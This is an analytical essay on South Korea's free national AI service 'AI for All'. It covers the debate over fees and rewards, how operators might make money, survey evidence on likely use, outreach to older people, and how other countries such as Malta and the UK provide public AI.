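In July the science ministry promised that the essential functions of AI for All would be free. Two weeks before the launch, President Lee told his cabinet that he disagreed.

### What President Lee said on 1 December

Lee asked Bae why people should switch from AI services they already found more convenient, according to 곽 (2026), in *'외국 AI 90% 성능, 공짜로 쓴다'…"12월 15일 '모두의 AI' 정식 서비스*. Bae answered that the ministry had first aimed to match the free versions of foreign services, but had seen little appeal in offering people what they already had. He said the Korean services now came close to the paid versions, and that their first advantage was that they were free.

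Lee was unconvinced, saying "I am against free," and asked for a way to charge for the service without burdening the public. He compared it to the National Museum of Korea, which charges no admission. He would rather the museum set a suitable price and refunded it in local currency, which is a voucher for use in a particular area. He thinks people won't respect what they receive unless they pay something, even if they get the money back. 최 (2026), in *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까*, also quotes him as saying that people treat free things as cheap.

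He also objected to how the companies are paid. The government funds the supposedly free service, and he argued that a company that keeps receiving a fixed amount has no reason to try hard. He suggested giving people coupons instead, so that the companies would have to compete for users.

The headline of 최's article raises the possibility that people will get their AI for All subscription fee back in local currency, and 최 expects officials to discuss returning the full fee or more. But 곽 reports that Lee gave the refund as an example for the museum and suggested coupons for AI for All.

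Lee doesn't oppose free public services in general. At the same meeting he complained that people must pay to look up the property register online, and he offered to cover the courts' costs from the budget if necessary. The two services could reasonably be treated differently, since showing one more person a register entry costs almost nothing, while every AI answer uses computing power. But Lee's reported argument about AI mainly concerned respect and competition.

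His other proposal was the data dividend. He argued that people who are used to foreign AI need an extra reason to choose a Korean service, and that they should share in the benefit because their data can improve the models. AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the dividend as a return for sharing records of AI use. 최 describes larger benefits for people who use the service more often. These could be quite different schemes, because a person might use the service every day but refuse to share her records.

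### Who would pay for the rewards

Several ministers joined in with ideas of their own. The table combines the accounts by 곽, 최 and 김.

| Idea | Who raised it | What a person would get | What is undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunded fee | 최, extending Lee's museum example | Local currency worth at least as much as the fee | The fee and who funds the refund |
| Coupons | Lee | Credit to use with an operator of their choice | The value, and what happens when it runs out |
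| Data dividend | Lee | A financial benefit for using domestic AI and producing data | The rate, the payer and which data count |
| Mileage | Bae, for sharing activity data | Points | What the points would buy |
| Study points | Lee | Points for learning with AI for All, perhaps convertible into local currency | What counts as studying |

Nobody appears to have said who would pay for these rewards. If the operators charged 5,000 won a month and reached their combined target of 15 million users, refunding the fees would cost 900 billion won a year, more than three times the programme's proposed budget for 2027. The operators would have the fee income, so the state could stop renting GPUs for them, but if it paid for the refunds it would still spend far more than under the present plan.

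Coupons could replace existing support instead of adding to it. If the ministry turned the entire budget into coupons for 15 million people, each person could direct about 1,400 won a month to an operator. The switch would change the companies' incentives less than Lee implied, because the ministry already expects to divide the GPU money according to use. His complaint about fixed payments applies most clearly to each operator's 10 billion won of direct support.

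If each question used up part of the coupon's value, the service would no longer be unlimited for anyone who couldn't pay more. The coupon would work better if it let people choose an operator each month and ask as many questions as they liked. But an operator would then receive the same amount per person regardless of use, and would have a financial reason to prefer people who asked fewer questions.

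If 15 million people each asked four questions a day, a data dividend of 10 won per question would cost about 219 billion won a year, nearly the programme's whole budget. Someone could also write a program that asked questions all day to collect the reward, which would occupy the GPUs and produce data that nobody wants. The ministry would need to cap the payments or reward only useful data. Judging usefulness means looking more closely at what people type, which adds to the privacy risks of earning money from prompts.

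The companies would be the natural ones to pay the dividend, since they benefit from the data. According to 안, Lee Jong-geun, the ministry official, said in July that operators could use people's data to improve their services if users consented or if the companies removed identifying details first. But the operators have no revenue from the services yet, and if the state paid the dividend in the meantime, taxpayers would be buying training data for three private groups.

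### What applies on 15 December

The services will open free of charge. Bae said so on 2 December, a day after Lee's remarks, The Korea Herald reported. No operator appears to have announced a subscription fee or a way to collect one, and introducing a fee in under two weeks would be difficult.

Most of Lee's ideas are compatible with Bae's promise of a free service. The government could reward people for using the service, or give them coupons that decide which operator gets the state's money, without asking anyone to pay. 이데일리 described vouchers and the data dividend as ways to encourage competition and attract users to services that stay free. Only a real fee would break the promise, even if it were fully refunded, because people would have to pay first.

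A fee for essential functions would also break the terms on which the companies bid. The ministry's Gong Jin-ho said in July that free access would remain the principle as the services became more sophisticated (Bahk, 2026, *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says*). The most likely outcome is that the basic services stay free through the launch period and the government tries some kind of reward in 2027. But Lee could still overrule his minister, and the government has not said how long it will consider the alternatives.

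### From earning credits to a state that steps back

Lee's proposal resembles one Bae made five months earlier. On 2 July, Bae wrote on social media that people's own AI agents would one day help with their research, jobs, housework and business. Advanced AI needs a lot of computing, so he suggested that people whose agents made a valuable contribution could receive points or credits for AI services, as 박 reported. He called this a "token economy", in which people earn credits, or tokens, by using and contributing to AI.

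Credits in Bae's token economy would be worth having only if some functions cost money, since nobody needs credits to use a free and unlimited service. The idea therefore depends on the paid features that the programme allows. It would still be cheaper than Lee's version, because an operator could honour credits with spare computing capacity at night, while local currency has to be worth its face value in a shop.

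Lee had already told The Economist in June that some of the excess profits from the AI boom should go to the public through a new mechanism similar to a basic income, according to 박 (2026), in *李대통령 “AI발 초과이익 일부, 국민에 배분하는 장치 필요”*. That plan would at least draw on existing profits, while the data dividend would reward people for using services that aren't profitable yet.

Kim Yong-beom, Lee's policy chief, made a different argument on 21 July, that the state should guarantee everyone a minimum of computing. He distinguished this from welfare payments: "If cash helps people consume, computing helps them produce." A dividend in local currency would blur that distinction, since people could spend it on groceries.

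Kim also argued in his Facebook post that the state should pay because the market would not get started on its own, as nobody would move first. He wanted the state to carry the early risk, help companies over the barriers they can't cross themselves, and "then step back". Developing, selling and using AI would remain the market's job.

This is a good argument for temporary support if the main barrier is the startup cost. A company may reasonably hesitate to build a public-service agent before it knows whether anyone will use it, and the state can share that risk. But much of the cost of AI for All comes from answering questions, which continues as long as people use the services, so the state will only have postponed the problem if they still lose money on free users in 2030.

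Under the July terms, companies must keep essential functions free even after the government-funded computing runs out, Bahk reported. The ministry can enforce this fairly easily while it controls the GPUs, because it can threaten to give them to someone else. Once support ends, it will need another penalty, or an operator could close its service or let the free service become so slow that people leave. The ministry does not appear to have published a penalty, a minimum standard for the free service after support ends, or the test it will use to decide that the market works.

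### Where the money could come from

Bae told the operators in September that AI for All would struggle to succeed without new services and business models, 안 reported. By late November it was still unclear how the services could stay free without state support, according to 최 and 윤. An industry source quoted by 윤 (2026), in *무료 AI에서 돈 버는 AI로…'모두의 AI' 사업성 시험대['모두의 AI' 기대와 현실⑤]*, warned that gaining free users and making a profit are separate matters, and wanted the free service to lead people to specialised ones.

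With 15 million users, the operators would need to earn about 16,700 won a year from each to replace the state's funding, and more to cover their own spending.

**Advertising** would have to bring in about 11 won per question if each person asked four a day. It fits the promise of free access because users pay nothing. But the July terms mention advertising only for specialised and advanced functions, which seems to rule it out in the basic chatbot, where most early questions will be asked. A Chinese column, *白嫖AI的日子，彻底结束了* (2026), argues that advertising suits AI poorly. A social network can add a user at very little cost, but each AI answer uses expensive computing, and people who want an accurate answer soon lose patience with one that tries to sell them something. The point about patience is stronger for a question about medicine than for one about running shoes, where a clearly labelled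 advertisement might even help.

**Commissions on bookings and purchases** look more promising for an agent. The operators have not announced any rates, but KT could earn commissions through its shopping and property partners, and Kakao through its planned payments in chat. If the commission were 3%, the average user would have to spend about 556,000 won a year through the service to replace the state's money. Someone who books holidays through it might spend that much, but a pensioner who uses it to ask about benefits probably would not.

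Commissions would give the AI's operator a reason to recommend the hotel that pays most. Operators should disclose commissions beside each recommendation and include hotels that pay nothing. This income will take time to arrive because most booking and payment functions have no confirmed launch date.

Paid tiers are the most common model abroad. The agent app Manus has a free plan and paid plans from $20 a month, according to 유 (2026) in *무료 정책 언제까지?···유료화 시험대 오른 AI 에이전트*. In China, ByteDance added monthly plans at 68, 200 and 500 yuan to its chatbot Doubao in June but kept a free basic version.

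By the ministry's figures, about 8% of South Korea's regular AI users pay for AI. If the same share of 15 million AI for All users paid, each paying user would have to spend around 17,700 won a month to replace the state's contribution. That is about 60% of the price of ChatGPT Plus, but Bae has promised that the free version will be almost as good as a paid foreign one, which would give people less reason to upgrade. Operators would probably have to sell agents that do more, and these cost more to run.

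With paid tiers, an operator could also classify long-document processing or faster answers as advanced features and charge for them, even if people considered them ordinary by 2029. The ministry should publish a list of free functions and update it every year. It should also require operators to run paid features on their own GPUs, because paying customers could otherwise get priority over free users on publicly funded machines.

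Charging **business customers** would conflict least with the two promises, since citizens wouldn't have to pay. KT could charge its partners for putting its AI on their sites, and Kakao could take a fee from developers who sell agents through its marketplace. These are possibilities, not announced prices. Even if the business service is profitable, an operator will keep subsidising free users only if they benefit the rest of the company.

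A free AI service could persuade people to stay with SK Telecom or KT as phone customers, or to spend more time in KakaoTalk. This indirect benefit may be the main reason the operators continue their services after state support ends, but it would favour people who are already valuable customers.

### Whether people should pay

The case for charging is better than Lee's remark about cheapness suggests. Payment gives operators income that depends on satisfying users instead of the ministry, and it discourages people from wasting scarce computing. It is also better evidence than free use that people find the service useful, since someone who pays 3,000 won a month for a year almost certainly does, while a free user may have opened it once by accident. And if operators learn to earn money while the state is still helping them, they will be less disrupted when that help ends.

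But a full refund would remove many of these benefits. If people know they will get back at least as much as they pay, the fee no longer discourages waste or shows what the service is worth to them. Lee's claim that payment creates respect might still hold, because paying could affect how people feel about a service even if they get the money back. But he offered no evidence for the claim, and it has obvious exceptions. At the same meeting, he compared learning AI to learning Hangul and arithmetic, which schools teach for free and hardly anyone despises.

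A fee would also defeat the purpose of reaching people who don't pay for AI now. They can already use ChatGPT for free, and even a small charge gives them a reason to stay there. Someone who wants to ask about a benefit by phone would need a way to pay and then a way to receive the refund, and some people wouldn't manage it. Lee said in June that tens of trillions of won in card and shopping points were unused, partly because people didn't know about them or couldn't use them (임, 2026, *李대통령 "사용되지 않는 포인트 수십조…지역화폐 전환 추진"*). Refunds for AI for All could easily go unclaimed too.

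Keeping the essential functions free therefore seems right, at least while the programme is trying to reach new users. The ministry could still adopt Lee's best idea, competition for users, by basing more of the state's funding on which services people choose, without charging them. If he still believes that payment makes people value a service, the government could offer a refundable subscription to a few thousand randomly chosen volunteers, give a similar group free access, and compare how many in each group still use it after three months.

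## Whether people will use it

No public usage figures will exist before the launch on 15 December. Until then, the evidence is the operators' targets, surveys and the record of the AI assistants that Korean companies already run. This evidence suggests that the operators can get several million people to try AI for All, but it is much less certain that those people will keep using it.

### The operators' targets

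Each operator wants 5 million monthly active users by the end of 2026. SK Telecom is aiming for about 10 million in 2027, Kim Ji-hoon said at the September kickoff. 안 recorded KT's Lee Jin-hyung as saying that his group would not chase users too aggressively. KT's figure of 20 million is its system's planned capacity, not a forecast of how many people will use it.

The whole programme aims for at least 10 million monthly users, according to 박 (2026), in *SKT·카카오·KT, '모두의 AI' 개발 시동…1000만 MAU 목표*. The operators' combined figure of 15 million would fit this goal if about 5 million were repeat counts of the same people, but it is unclear whether the programme's goal counts each person only once.

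A launch on 15 December leaves 17 days in 2026, counting launch day. To reach 5 million users by the end of the year, each operator would have to add about 294,000 a day. Pickle, a private agent, gained about 10,000 a day in its first 40 days.

Pickle came from a small team, though, and the operators already have many millions of customers. Five million is about a tenth of KakaoTalk's users and 22% of SK Telecom's 22.5 million mobile lines. If Kakao sent everyone a notification and one person in ten tapped it once, it would almost reach its target in a day. KT will probably find this harder, because people need a Daum account to log in.

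SK Telecom could also move people to A.All from A., its existing assistant, which it said in August had 10 million monthly users. If half of them switched, SK Telecom would meet its target without reaching anyone new to AI. At least one operator will therefore probably be able to announce 5 million users in January, but that number alone would be weak evidence of demand.

### Who has heard of AI for All

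Few people knew much about the programme when the research company Opensurvey polled 1,000 people aged 20 to 59 for Financial News on 30 September. Of those polled, 46.9% had never heard of AI for All, 42.7% knew only the name, and 10.4% knew what it was (윤, 2026, *"챗GPT·제미나이에 익숙한데"… 인지도·품질 신뢰에 달렸다*).

The poll also asked how the service would compare with ChatGPT, Gemini and other foreign AI. Of the respondents, 37.4% expected it to be worse, 40.2% about the same and 14.6% better. Since nine in ten didn't know what the programme involved, these answers are mostly guesses based on the reputation of Korean AI. They still matter, because people who expect a weaker chatbot have little reason to try it. But more than half expected the service to be at least as good as its foreign rivals, which could be enough to get them to use it if it is also free and unlimited.

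Financial News gave the margin of error as 2.02 percentage points at 80% confidence, or about 3.1 points at the usual 95%. A bigger problem is that the poll left out everyone over 59, about 15 million people, including many of those the programme is most meant to reach.

SK Telecom's own survey produced much more favourable results, which *SKT ‘모두의AI’ 기대감 높다...가입자 10명 중 8명 "이용 의향"* (홍, 2026) reported on 26 November.

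| | Opensurvey poll | SK Telecom survey |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Financial News | SK Telecom |
| Respondents | 1,000 people aged 20 to 59 | 1,064 SK Telecom subscribers |
| Date | 30 September | Published 26 November |
| Had heard of AI for All | 53.1% | 80.4% |
| Knew what it involves | 10.4% | 27.3% in detail, 53.1% to some extent |
| View of the service | 37.4% expect worse quality than foreign AI, 14.6% better | 84.6% would use it |

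Awareness may well have risen between the surveys, since the closed beta and the public naming contest took place in those eight weeks. But the respondents are too different for a comparison to measure any increase. SK Telecom surveyed its own customers about a product it was about to launch, and it does not appear to have published how it selected them. People who answer a phone company's questions about AI are probably more interested in the subject than people who ignore the questions.

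### Why "I would use it" can mislead

The 84.6% combines two different answers. Only 24.3% of SK Telecom's respondents said they actively wanted to try the service, while 60.3% said they would use it if they had the chance. People can easily agree to try a free service they have never seen, but to use it they have to remember it after the launch, find the number or website, and break the habit of opening ChatGPT.

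The following estimates assume that the survey represents all of SK Telecom's lines, with one person per line. If everyone in the keen group followed through, A.All would have about 5.5 million users. If half of the keen group and a tenth of the less committed group did, it would have 4.1 million. If a fifth of the keen group and a fiftieth of the less committed did, it would have 1.4 million. The survey is consistent with all three outcomes, so it can't show whether SK Telecom will reach its target.

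Online polls also tend to overrepresent people who like AI. In the Opensurvey poll, 87.7% had used generative AI in the previous three months. In the science ministry's 2025 internet survey, only 75.3% of people in their 20s had ever tried it, according to NewsTomato's *생성형 AI 경험률 60대 14% 그쳐…KT, 은퇴자 활용 AI 교육 확대* (2026). A year's growth in use must account for some of that gap.

Growth is less likely to explain the difference in paying users. *소비자 64% "생성형 AI, 답변 부정확"⋯결제는 '月 2만원 미만' 최다* (안 and 최, 2026) reported that 42% of 802 adults in iNews24's October poll paid for an AI service. The ministry's estimate of 1.8 million paying users is only about 4% of adults.

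The surveys are more useful for showing what people want. In the iNews24 poll, 59% said accuracy and reliability mattered most when choosing an AI service, and 64% complained of inaccurate answers. Accuracy also received the lowest satisfaction score, 3.5 out of 5. People are not entirely happy with the services they use now, but a Korean service would have to be noticeably more accurate to benefit from that, and the evidence on Korean models gives little reason to expect such an improvement soon.

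SK Telecom's subscribers ranked accuracy and quality (31.8%) just ahead of convenient links to other services (30.6%). Among teenagers, 53% chose the links. The most popular uses were everyday ones such as shopping, entertainment and travel (31.1%), followed by public administration (23.6%) and care and health (20%). Much of this depends on agent functions that won't be ready in December. Bae said on 1 December that the services might not be finished until the end of 2027, 송 reported.

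An early visitor may therefore find an ordinary chatbot, lose interest and miss the improvements. 정 (2026), in *'모두의 AI'는 국민이 만든다*, argues that people can help improve the service by using it, reporting errors and finding new uses for it. The column notes that ChatGPT also made frequent factual and arithmetical mistakes at first and improved with user feedback. But the operators of AI for All can't count on users being as patient, because ChatGPT's early users had few better alternatives, while anyone disappointed by AI for All can go back to ChatGPT.

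### How Korean assistants have done so far

Kakao and SK Telecom have millions of customers, but neither is yet a leader in AI assistants. Among the 877 people in the Opensurvey poll who had used generative AI in the previous three months, only 7.2% said they had tried Kakao's Kanana and 6.7% SK Telecom's A., compared with 85.4% for ChatGPT. Only about 60 people named each Korean service, so the poll can't show which of the two is ahead.

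If the result for A. holds for everyone aged 20 to 59, about 1.7 million people have tried it, far below SK Telecom's 10 million monthly users. In the October poll, 12% said they used A., which would be a little over 5 million adults, or about half of SK Telecom's figure.

SK Telecom's count may still be right. A. also handles phone calls and summarises them, and people who use it for this may not think of it as generative AI. The company may also count anyone who opens the app, however briefly. But if the operators count AI for All users in the same way, they could report several times as many as a survey would find.

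Offering a chatbot through KakaoTalk does not guarantee that people will use it. Most of the country uses the messenger, but few of the poll's respondents had tried Kanana, Kakao's own chatbot. TokTok Baksa has some advantages over Kanana, including public funding and a promise of help with public services. But people open KakaoTalk to talk to friends and family, so they will need another reason to use a chatbot there.

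### Reaching people who avoid apps

The strongest argument for AI for All is that it could reach people who don't use AI. In the ministry's 2025 survey, only 14.3% of people in their 60s and 4.9% of those aged 70 or over had ever tried generative AI. That means roughly 13 million people aged 60 or over had never tried it.

Overall, 44.5% of people in that survey said they had ever used generative AI. The bidding documents gave the same figure for regular users, so they probably overstate regular use and understate how many new people the programme could reach.

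Older people's use of AI may have risen since, but other surveys also show a large age gap. In a 2025 survey of 5,500 people, four in ten Seoul residents had used generative AI, nearly triple the share two years earlier (The Korea Times, *AI use triples among Seoul residents, but generational divide persists*, 2026). Only two in ten older residents felt prepared for the AI era, according to Asia Business Daily's *4 Out of 10 Seoul Residents Use Generative AI...Distinct Generational Divide Evident*.

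Gallup Korea found in July 2026 that 96% of people aged 60 or over use a smartphone, but many still ask their families to book train tickets or order at self-service kiosks (김, 2026, *60대 이상 96%가 스마트폰 쓰지만...기차표 예약도 키오스크도 "얘야, 대신 해다오"*). Lack of a smartphone therefore isn't the main barrier to using the service.

Interviews that Financial News published on 22 November help explain this. A man in his 80s in Seoul's Tapgol Park said he could make calls and check text messages but found it hard to install apps or sign up for services. When several notices appeared on the screen, he didn't know which to press. A man in his 60s watched YouTube but rarely tried a new app. He asked his children for help and felt bad about asking every time.

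SK Telecom's telephone service would suit both men. It needs no installation or screen, the two things they struggle with, and they could ask as many questions as they liked without bothering anyone. Kakao's approach could help the man who watches YouTube, if he already uses KakaoTalk. Yoo Yong-ha, who leads the project at Kakao, said in October that people would not need to know which tool to use or phrase their request perfectly, 변 reported.

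Easier access won't be enough for everyone. In the ministry's survey, about a quarter of people aged 60 or over who had never used generative AI said they didn't know how. Some of the others may see no use for it. A man in his 70s in the park had heard of AI on the news but had little idea what people did with it, so he would need more than a phone number to know what to ask.

Fraud is another obstacle. Older people have heard many warnings about voice phishing, in which criminals phone and pretend to be officials or relatives. Calling a published number is safer than answering an unknown one, but criminals could imitate A.All or claim to be calling on its behalf. The operators should promise that the AI will never phone people to ask for money or passwords, and repeat that promise in every advertisement.

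Teaching in person could deal with both problems. The government has increased its AI and digital learning centres from 37 to 69 this year, and instructors now visit more than 6,000 places such as senior centres, up from 4,200 last year. KT is running a four-week trial course, taught by its retired employees, for about 20 people in their 60s who live alone. But there are 13 million people to reach, or more than 2,000 for each place the instructors visit. Greatly expanding these lessons would probably bring the programme more older users than another advertising campaign.

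Some older people will benefit without using the services themselves. If a daughter asks TokTok Baksa about her father's pension and then helps him apply, the programme has achieved its aim, though only she will appear in the usage figures.

### Figures that would count as success

SK Telecom's Kim Ji-hoon has proposed better measures than his company's own user target. *SKT "AI가 대신 전화해 병원·택시 예약⋯실행형 에이전트로 승부"* (서, 2026) reports that he, like his colleague Yoo Kyung-sang, puts completed tasks first, ahead of monthly users. He also stressed repeat use, because companies have many ways to get people to try a service once, but getting them back within a week is much harder.

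The ministry does not appear to have published any thresholds for success beyond user numbers. These would be demanding but realistic:

| Measure | Level that would count as success | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| December users who are still active in March 2027 | 40% | Ten million early users would become 4 million lasting ones, about half of Gemini's monthly users in April 2026 |
| People using at least one service each month by the end of 2027 | 10 million, counting each person once | This is the programme's own goal without double counting |
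| Monthly users aged 60 or over by the end of 2027 | 3 million | About 1.5 million people in this age group had ever tried generative AI in the 2025 survey |
| Users who had rarely or never used AI before | A quarter | The programme would otherwise mainly give existing AI users another chatbot |
| Certificates and applications that the AI completes correctly | 95% | A higher failure rate would send too many people back to the office or website |

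Retention is the best early test because publicity can't keep people using a service for long. If fewer than one in five of December's users remained in March, it would suggest that most people had tried the services out of curiosity and not found them useful, even if all three operators had announced 5 million users in January. Later on, the number of older users deserves the most weight, since few of them would otherwise have used AI. Three million users over 60 would be an achievement even if the programme missed its overall goal.

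Outsiders will find it hard to check most of these numbers. WiseApp Retail estimates how many people open an app, so it would probably miss people who phone A.All or open TokTok Baksa inside KakaoTalk, the two routes the programme most depends on to reach new users. The operators will hold the only complete records and have a reason to count generously, because more use could bring them more state-funded GPUs. The ministry should set one definition of an active user, have an independent auditor check the figures, and publish them every month by age group, with returning users shown separately.

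## How other countries read the programme

Foreign writers began judging AI for All months before the public could use it. A September 2026 TechRadar article took its headline, "Other governments will be watching this closely", from a quote by Nik Kairinos, whose company sells AI testing. He predicted this because he expects most governments to face the same choice within a few years, but he did not name any that were already watching.

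### An experiment with a blueprint inside it

Eric Hal Schwartz, who wrote the article, is more sceptical than its headline suggests. He calls South Korea "a very expensive live experiment rather than a blueprint". He does see a "real blueprint" in one part of the programme, the use of AI tied to public services. His example is an assistant that identifies which parental benefit a person qualifies for, finds the form, explains the confusing sections and helps submit it. He thinks public spending is justified for this kind of service but not for a general chatbot.

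He objects to state-funded general chatbots because he thinks the technology moves too fast. Even if a government caught up with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic this year, taxpayers would have to pay again every year to keep up with them and any new competitors.

John Park of the agent start-up AGI, Inc. supports him. Park told Schwartz it was "not rational" to spend money on an unlimited chatbot that competes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. He would add AI to services people already use, such as the government's call centre, benefit applications and tax help, and treat it as an ordinary running cost, like a website. Park has a commercial reason to prefer agents because his company makes them. He also called South Korea "a successful example" of raising AI adoption, which was premature in September, before even the closed beta had started.

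The race Schwartz describes is real, but most of its cost is in developing models, which falls outside AI for All. The largest part of the programme's proposed 2027 budget is for renting GPUs, which operators can use to run better models as they appear. South Korea was already paying for model development before it called for bids. A country with no development project of its own would have to start one or do without domestic models.

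Schwartz also leaves out the best argument for offering a general chatbot as a public service, which is that people would get into the habit of using it. Someone who needs help with a benefit twice a year may forget in between that a government assistant exists. If she also asks it for recipes every week, she is more likely to think of it when she loses her job. But this works only if she prefers AI for All to other chatbots when she wants a recipe.

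His distinction will be harder to test because NIPA has postponed many of the agents until 2027. On 15 December, foreign observers will mostly see general chatbots, the part he advises them not to copy.

### How Korean officials answer

In reply, the Korean government argues that a country can't simply buy AI when it needs it. Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, wrote in July that AI does not improve by itself after purchase. On this view, the state should act as a "market organiser" that brings users to Korean models.

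장 (2026), in *해외 정부와 다르다"…AI G3 노린 韓, 전국민 무료 AI 내세운 까닭은*, quotes a similar argument from Lee Seung-hyun, a former official on the state's digital-government committee. Lee now works for the AI search company Liner, which belongs to SK Telecom's group and stands to gain from the programme. He thinks a lack of large-scale use holds Korean models back more than a lack of ability. He considers it clever to allow some foreign models at first, since they can make up for weak spots while Korean companies collect data and learn to run a mass service. 장 reports that the state doesn't pay for the foreign share, so operators have a financial reason to reduce it.

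This benefit depends on the companies that train the models learning from what happens in the services. 장 notes that if records of agents' actions, errors and breakdowns stay with the operators, the country will get less from both its training budget and its service budget. Any sharing would also have to respect the privacy limits on benefit claims.

Officials also now have a concrete example of foreign AI becoming unavailable. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that Ha Jung-woo, the new standing vice-chairman of the presidential AI strategy council, warned on 31 August that export controls on the most advanced models could return at any time, citing a US control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June. This makes the argument against depending on foreign AI stronger than it was in July, when officials spoke mostly of price rises and usage limits. But it better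 supports continuing to develop advanced Korean models than giving everyone a chatbot, since few people need a top-tier model for tasks such as drafting a letter. Ha wanted a review of whether the foundation-model project can still narrow the gap.

The minister, Bae, defended the programme on 1 December in terms similar to Schwartz's view. He said it would be a lie to claim that Korean services had caught up with foreign ones in reasoning, though he thought they were close. 곽 reported that Bae saw the biggest advantage as letting people deal with the whole of government in one place, from taxes to resident registration.

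Bae's ministry and the interior ministry are working with 27 central and local government bodies on 46 AI projects. They planned to release 31 this year and 15 next year, and Bae wants to connect ministries' services to AI for All. Citizens could use only some of these projects through a chatbot. Tax advice and consulting for small businesses, two of Bae's examples, would work well, but his others included wildfire forecasts and searches for people lost at sea, which are mainly tools for officials.

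Bae also claimed that AI for All would know where a user is, while people have to tell foreign services their location. Phone apps can ask for permission to use a person's location, so this is a much weaker advantage than a connection to tax records, which a foreign company would find hard to match.

Schwartz therefore seems right about which part of the programme deserves more public money. The Korean officials have a reasonable case for funding the general chatbot too, but their case depends on industrial aims that many other governments don't share.

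### Access is the easier part

Henry Haggard of the Korea Economic Institute of America, a Washington think tank, is much more enthusiastic. He calls AI for All the most ambitious industrial policy bet Seoul has made in a generation and predicted that the government would almost certainly deliver it on time. His main criticism concerns what happens once people have access.

Haggard argues that a government can provide access to AI by selecting the operators, supplying the GPUs and opening the service, but that whether people benefit depends on what AI does to their work and how companies and public bodies use it to make decisions. He thinks South Korea still has to build the capacity to evaluate how these systems affect hiring, credit and public services.

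A man who asks A.All for help with a loan application may write a better one, but the bank may also use AI to score it, and that model could give him a lower score because of his neighbourhood. He couldn't learn this from the free chatbot. Someone with the legal power and technical skill would have to test the bank's system with many applications that were identical except for the address.

The same kind of test would be useful for AI for All. An evaluator could describe one family's circumstances in formal Korean, in dialect and haltingly, as a nervous caller might, then check whether the service found the same benefits each time. If it didn't, people who explain themselves well would get more from the service, even though everyone has access to it.

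South Korea's AI Safety Institute is the closest the country has to a body that checks the national AI service's answers. According to Haggard, it represents the country in an international network of such institutes, leads a consortium of about two dozen companies and academic bodies, and runs a task force on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These tasks are important, but they are very different from checking whether the service gives a pensioner correct information about housing support.

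Haggard thinks the institute needs more money. He cites a doubled budget of 15.2 billion won, but that figure is the science ministry's budget for AI safety technology, and he gives no separate figure for the institute. The same draft budget would raise the ministry's total AI spending by 84% to 9.4 trillion won. Together, these increases imply that safety technology's share of the ministry's AI spending would rise only slightly, from about 0.15% this year to about 0.16%.

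The comparison is limited because most of the AI budget goes to hardware, and a good evaluation team needs far fewer GPUs than a company training a model. Other parts of the budget may pay for safety work too. Still, 15.2 billion won has to cover research on a technology the government wants the entire population to use.

South Korea is ahead in AI legislation. Its AI Basic Act already applies, while the European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI until December 2027 and the United States has no general AI law, as Haggard points out. But a law requiring companies to manage risks works poorly if nobody can check whether they do.

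He also recommends a new centre to research economic disruption, alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and other risks, ideally financed by Korean companies with American help. South Korea holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2028, and he thinks the centre would support its claim to leadership.

A notice on Haggard's article says that his institute distributes it on behalf of the Korea Institute for International Economic Policy, which the South Korean government funds, and refers readers to the US Department of Justice for more information. Haggard states that the views are his own. The connection is a reason to discount his praise and his confident prediction about the launch. His warning about evaluation deserves more weight because it is less flattering to Seoul, although it also supports the closer US-Korean cooperation that his institute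 promotes.

### What other governments offer

Other governments have mostly chosen to build an assistant for official information or to give people access to a commercial product. The table compares these services with AI for All. TechRadar and 장 describe the British, French and Singaporean assistants but do not name their models. The assistants are presumably publicly funded, since they are government services.

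| Programme | Who can use it | Whose model | Who pays | Acts or answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for All, South Korea | All residents | Mostly Korean companies' | The state and the operators | Answers at launch, with more agents later |
| GOV.UK Chat, United Kingdom | Users of the government's app | Not named | Presumably the state | Answers |
| VICA, Singapore | People dealing with government agencies | Not named | Presumably the state | Mainly answers |
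| Health chatbot and assistant, France | Planned | Not named | Presumably the state | Planned to answer |
| AI għal Kulħadd, Malta | Residents aged 14 and over who complete a course | OpenAI's or Microsoft's | Terms undisclosed | General assistant |
| Course subscriptions, Singapore | Eligible citizens aged 18 and over who attend a course | Selected commercial tools | Government scheme | Depends on the tool |
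| Youth subscriptions, Malaysia | 100,000 people aged 18 to 30 | Commercial AI software | Government scheme | Depends on the tool |

GOV.UK Chat is the closest to what Schwartz recommends. Britain launched it in its government app in May. It uses official information to answer questions about matters such as benefits, pensions, housing and job training. People can ask in ordinary language instead of searching through web pages, but they still have to make any applications themselves. The service doesn't handle general tasks such as planning holidays or writing essays, so it needs much less computing and gives users fewer ways to misuse it.

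Singapore covers public information, office work and individual access to AI through separate projects, without requiring a national chatbot. More than 60 government agencies use VICA, a conversational AI platform. Pair is an internal tool that helps civil servants with research, drafting and ideas. Since 16 September, Singapore has also offered six months of selected premium AI tools to eligible adult citizens who attend one of its chosen AI courses, according to *Singapore launches over 200 AI courses, new skills centre* (Tan, 2026).

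Malaysia's offer is smaller, at 100,000 free subscriptions for young people. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim urged them to sign up as part of making the country an "AI Nation", according to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026). France had only announced plans for a public health chatbot and a conversational assistant when Schwartz wrote in September.

The larger countries in 장's comparison direct more of their support to institutions. India has secured more than 18,000 AI processors and supplies them to start-ups and researchers for up to 40% less than the normal cost. The United States concentrates on AI in federal agencies, while China concentrates on government services and on companies' access to computing and models.

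### Malta's national subscription

Malta is the most useful comparison because it adopted the alternative South Korea rejected. OpenAI (2026) announced on 16 May that Maltese citizens would be able to get ChatGPT Plus free for a year. The programme is called *AI għal Kulħadd*, which also means "AI for All".

People in Malta first have to complete an online course that takes about two hours. According to Thian, in *Malta first in the world to roll out free premium AI access*, they sign in with their national digital identity, take the course in Maltese or English, and then receive an email with access to ChatGPT Plus or a Microsoft 365 subscription that includes Copilot. The University of Malta helped develop the course, which covers the basics of AI, its everyday uses and learning with it.

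More than 29,000 people registered for Malta's AI għal Kulħadd programme in its first seven weeks and 15,839 finished, The Malta Independent reported in July 2026 (*More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme*). By early November about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished, according to Illum (*Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*).

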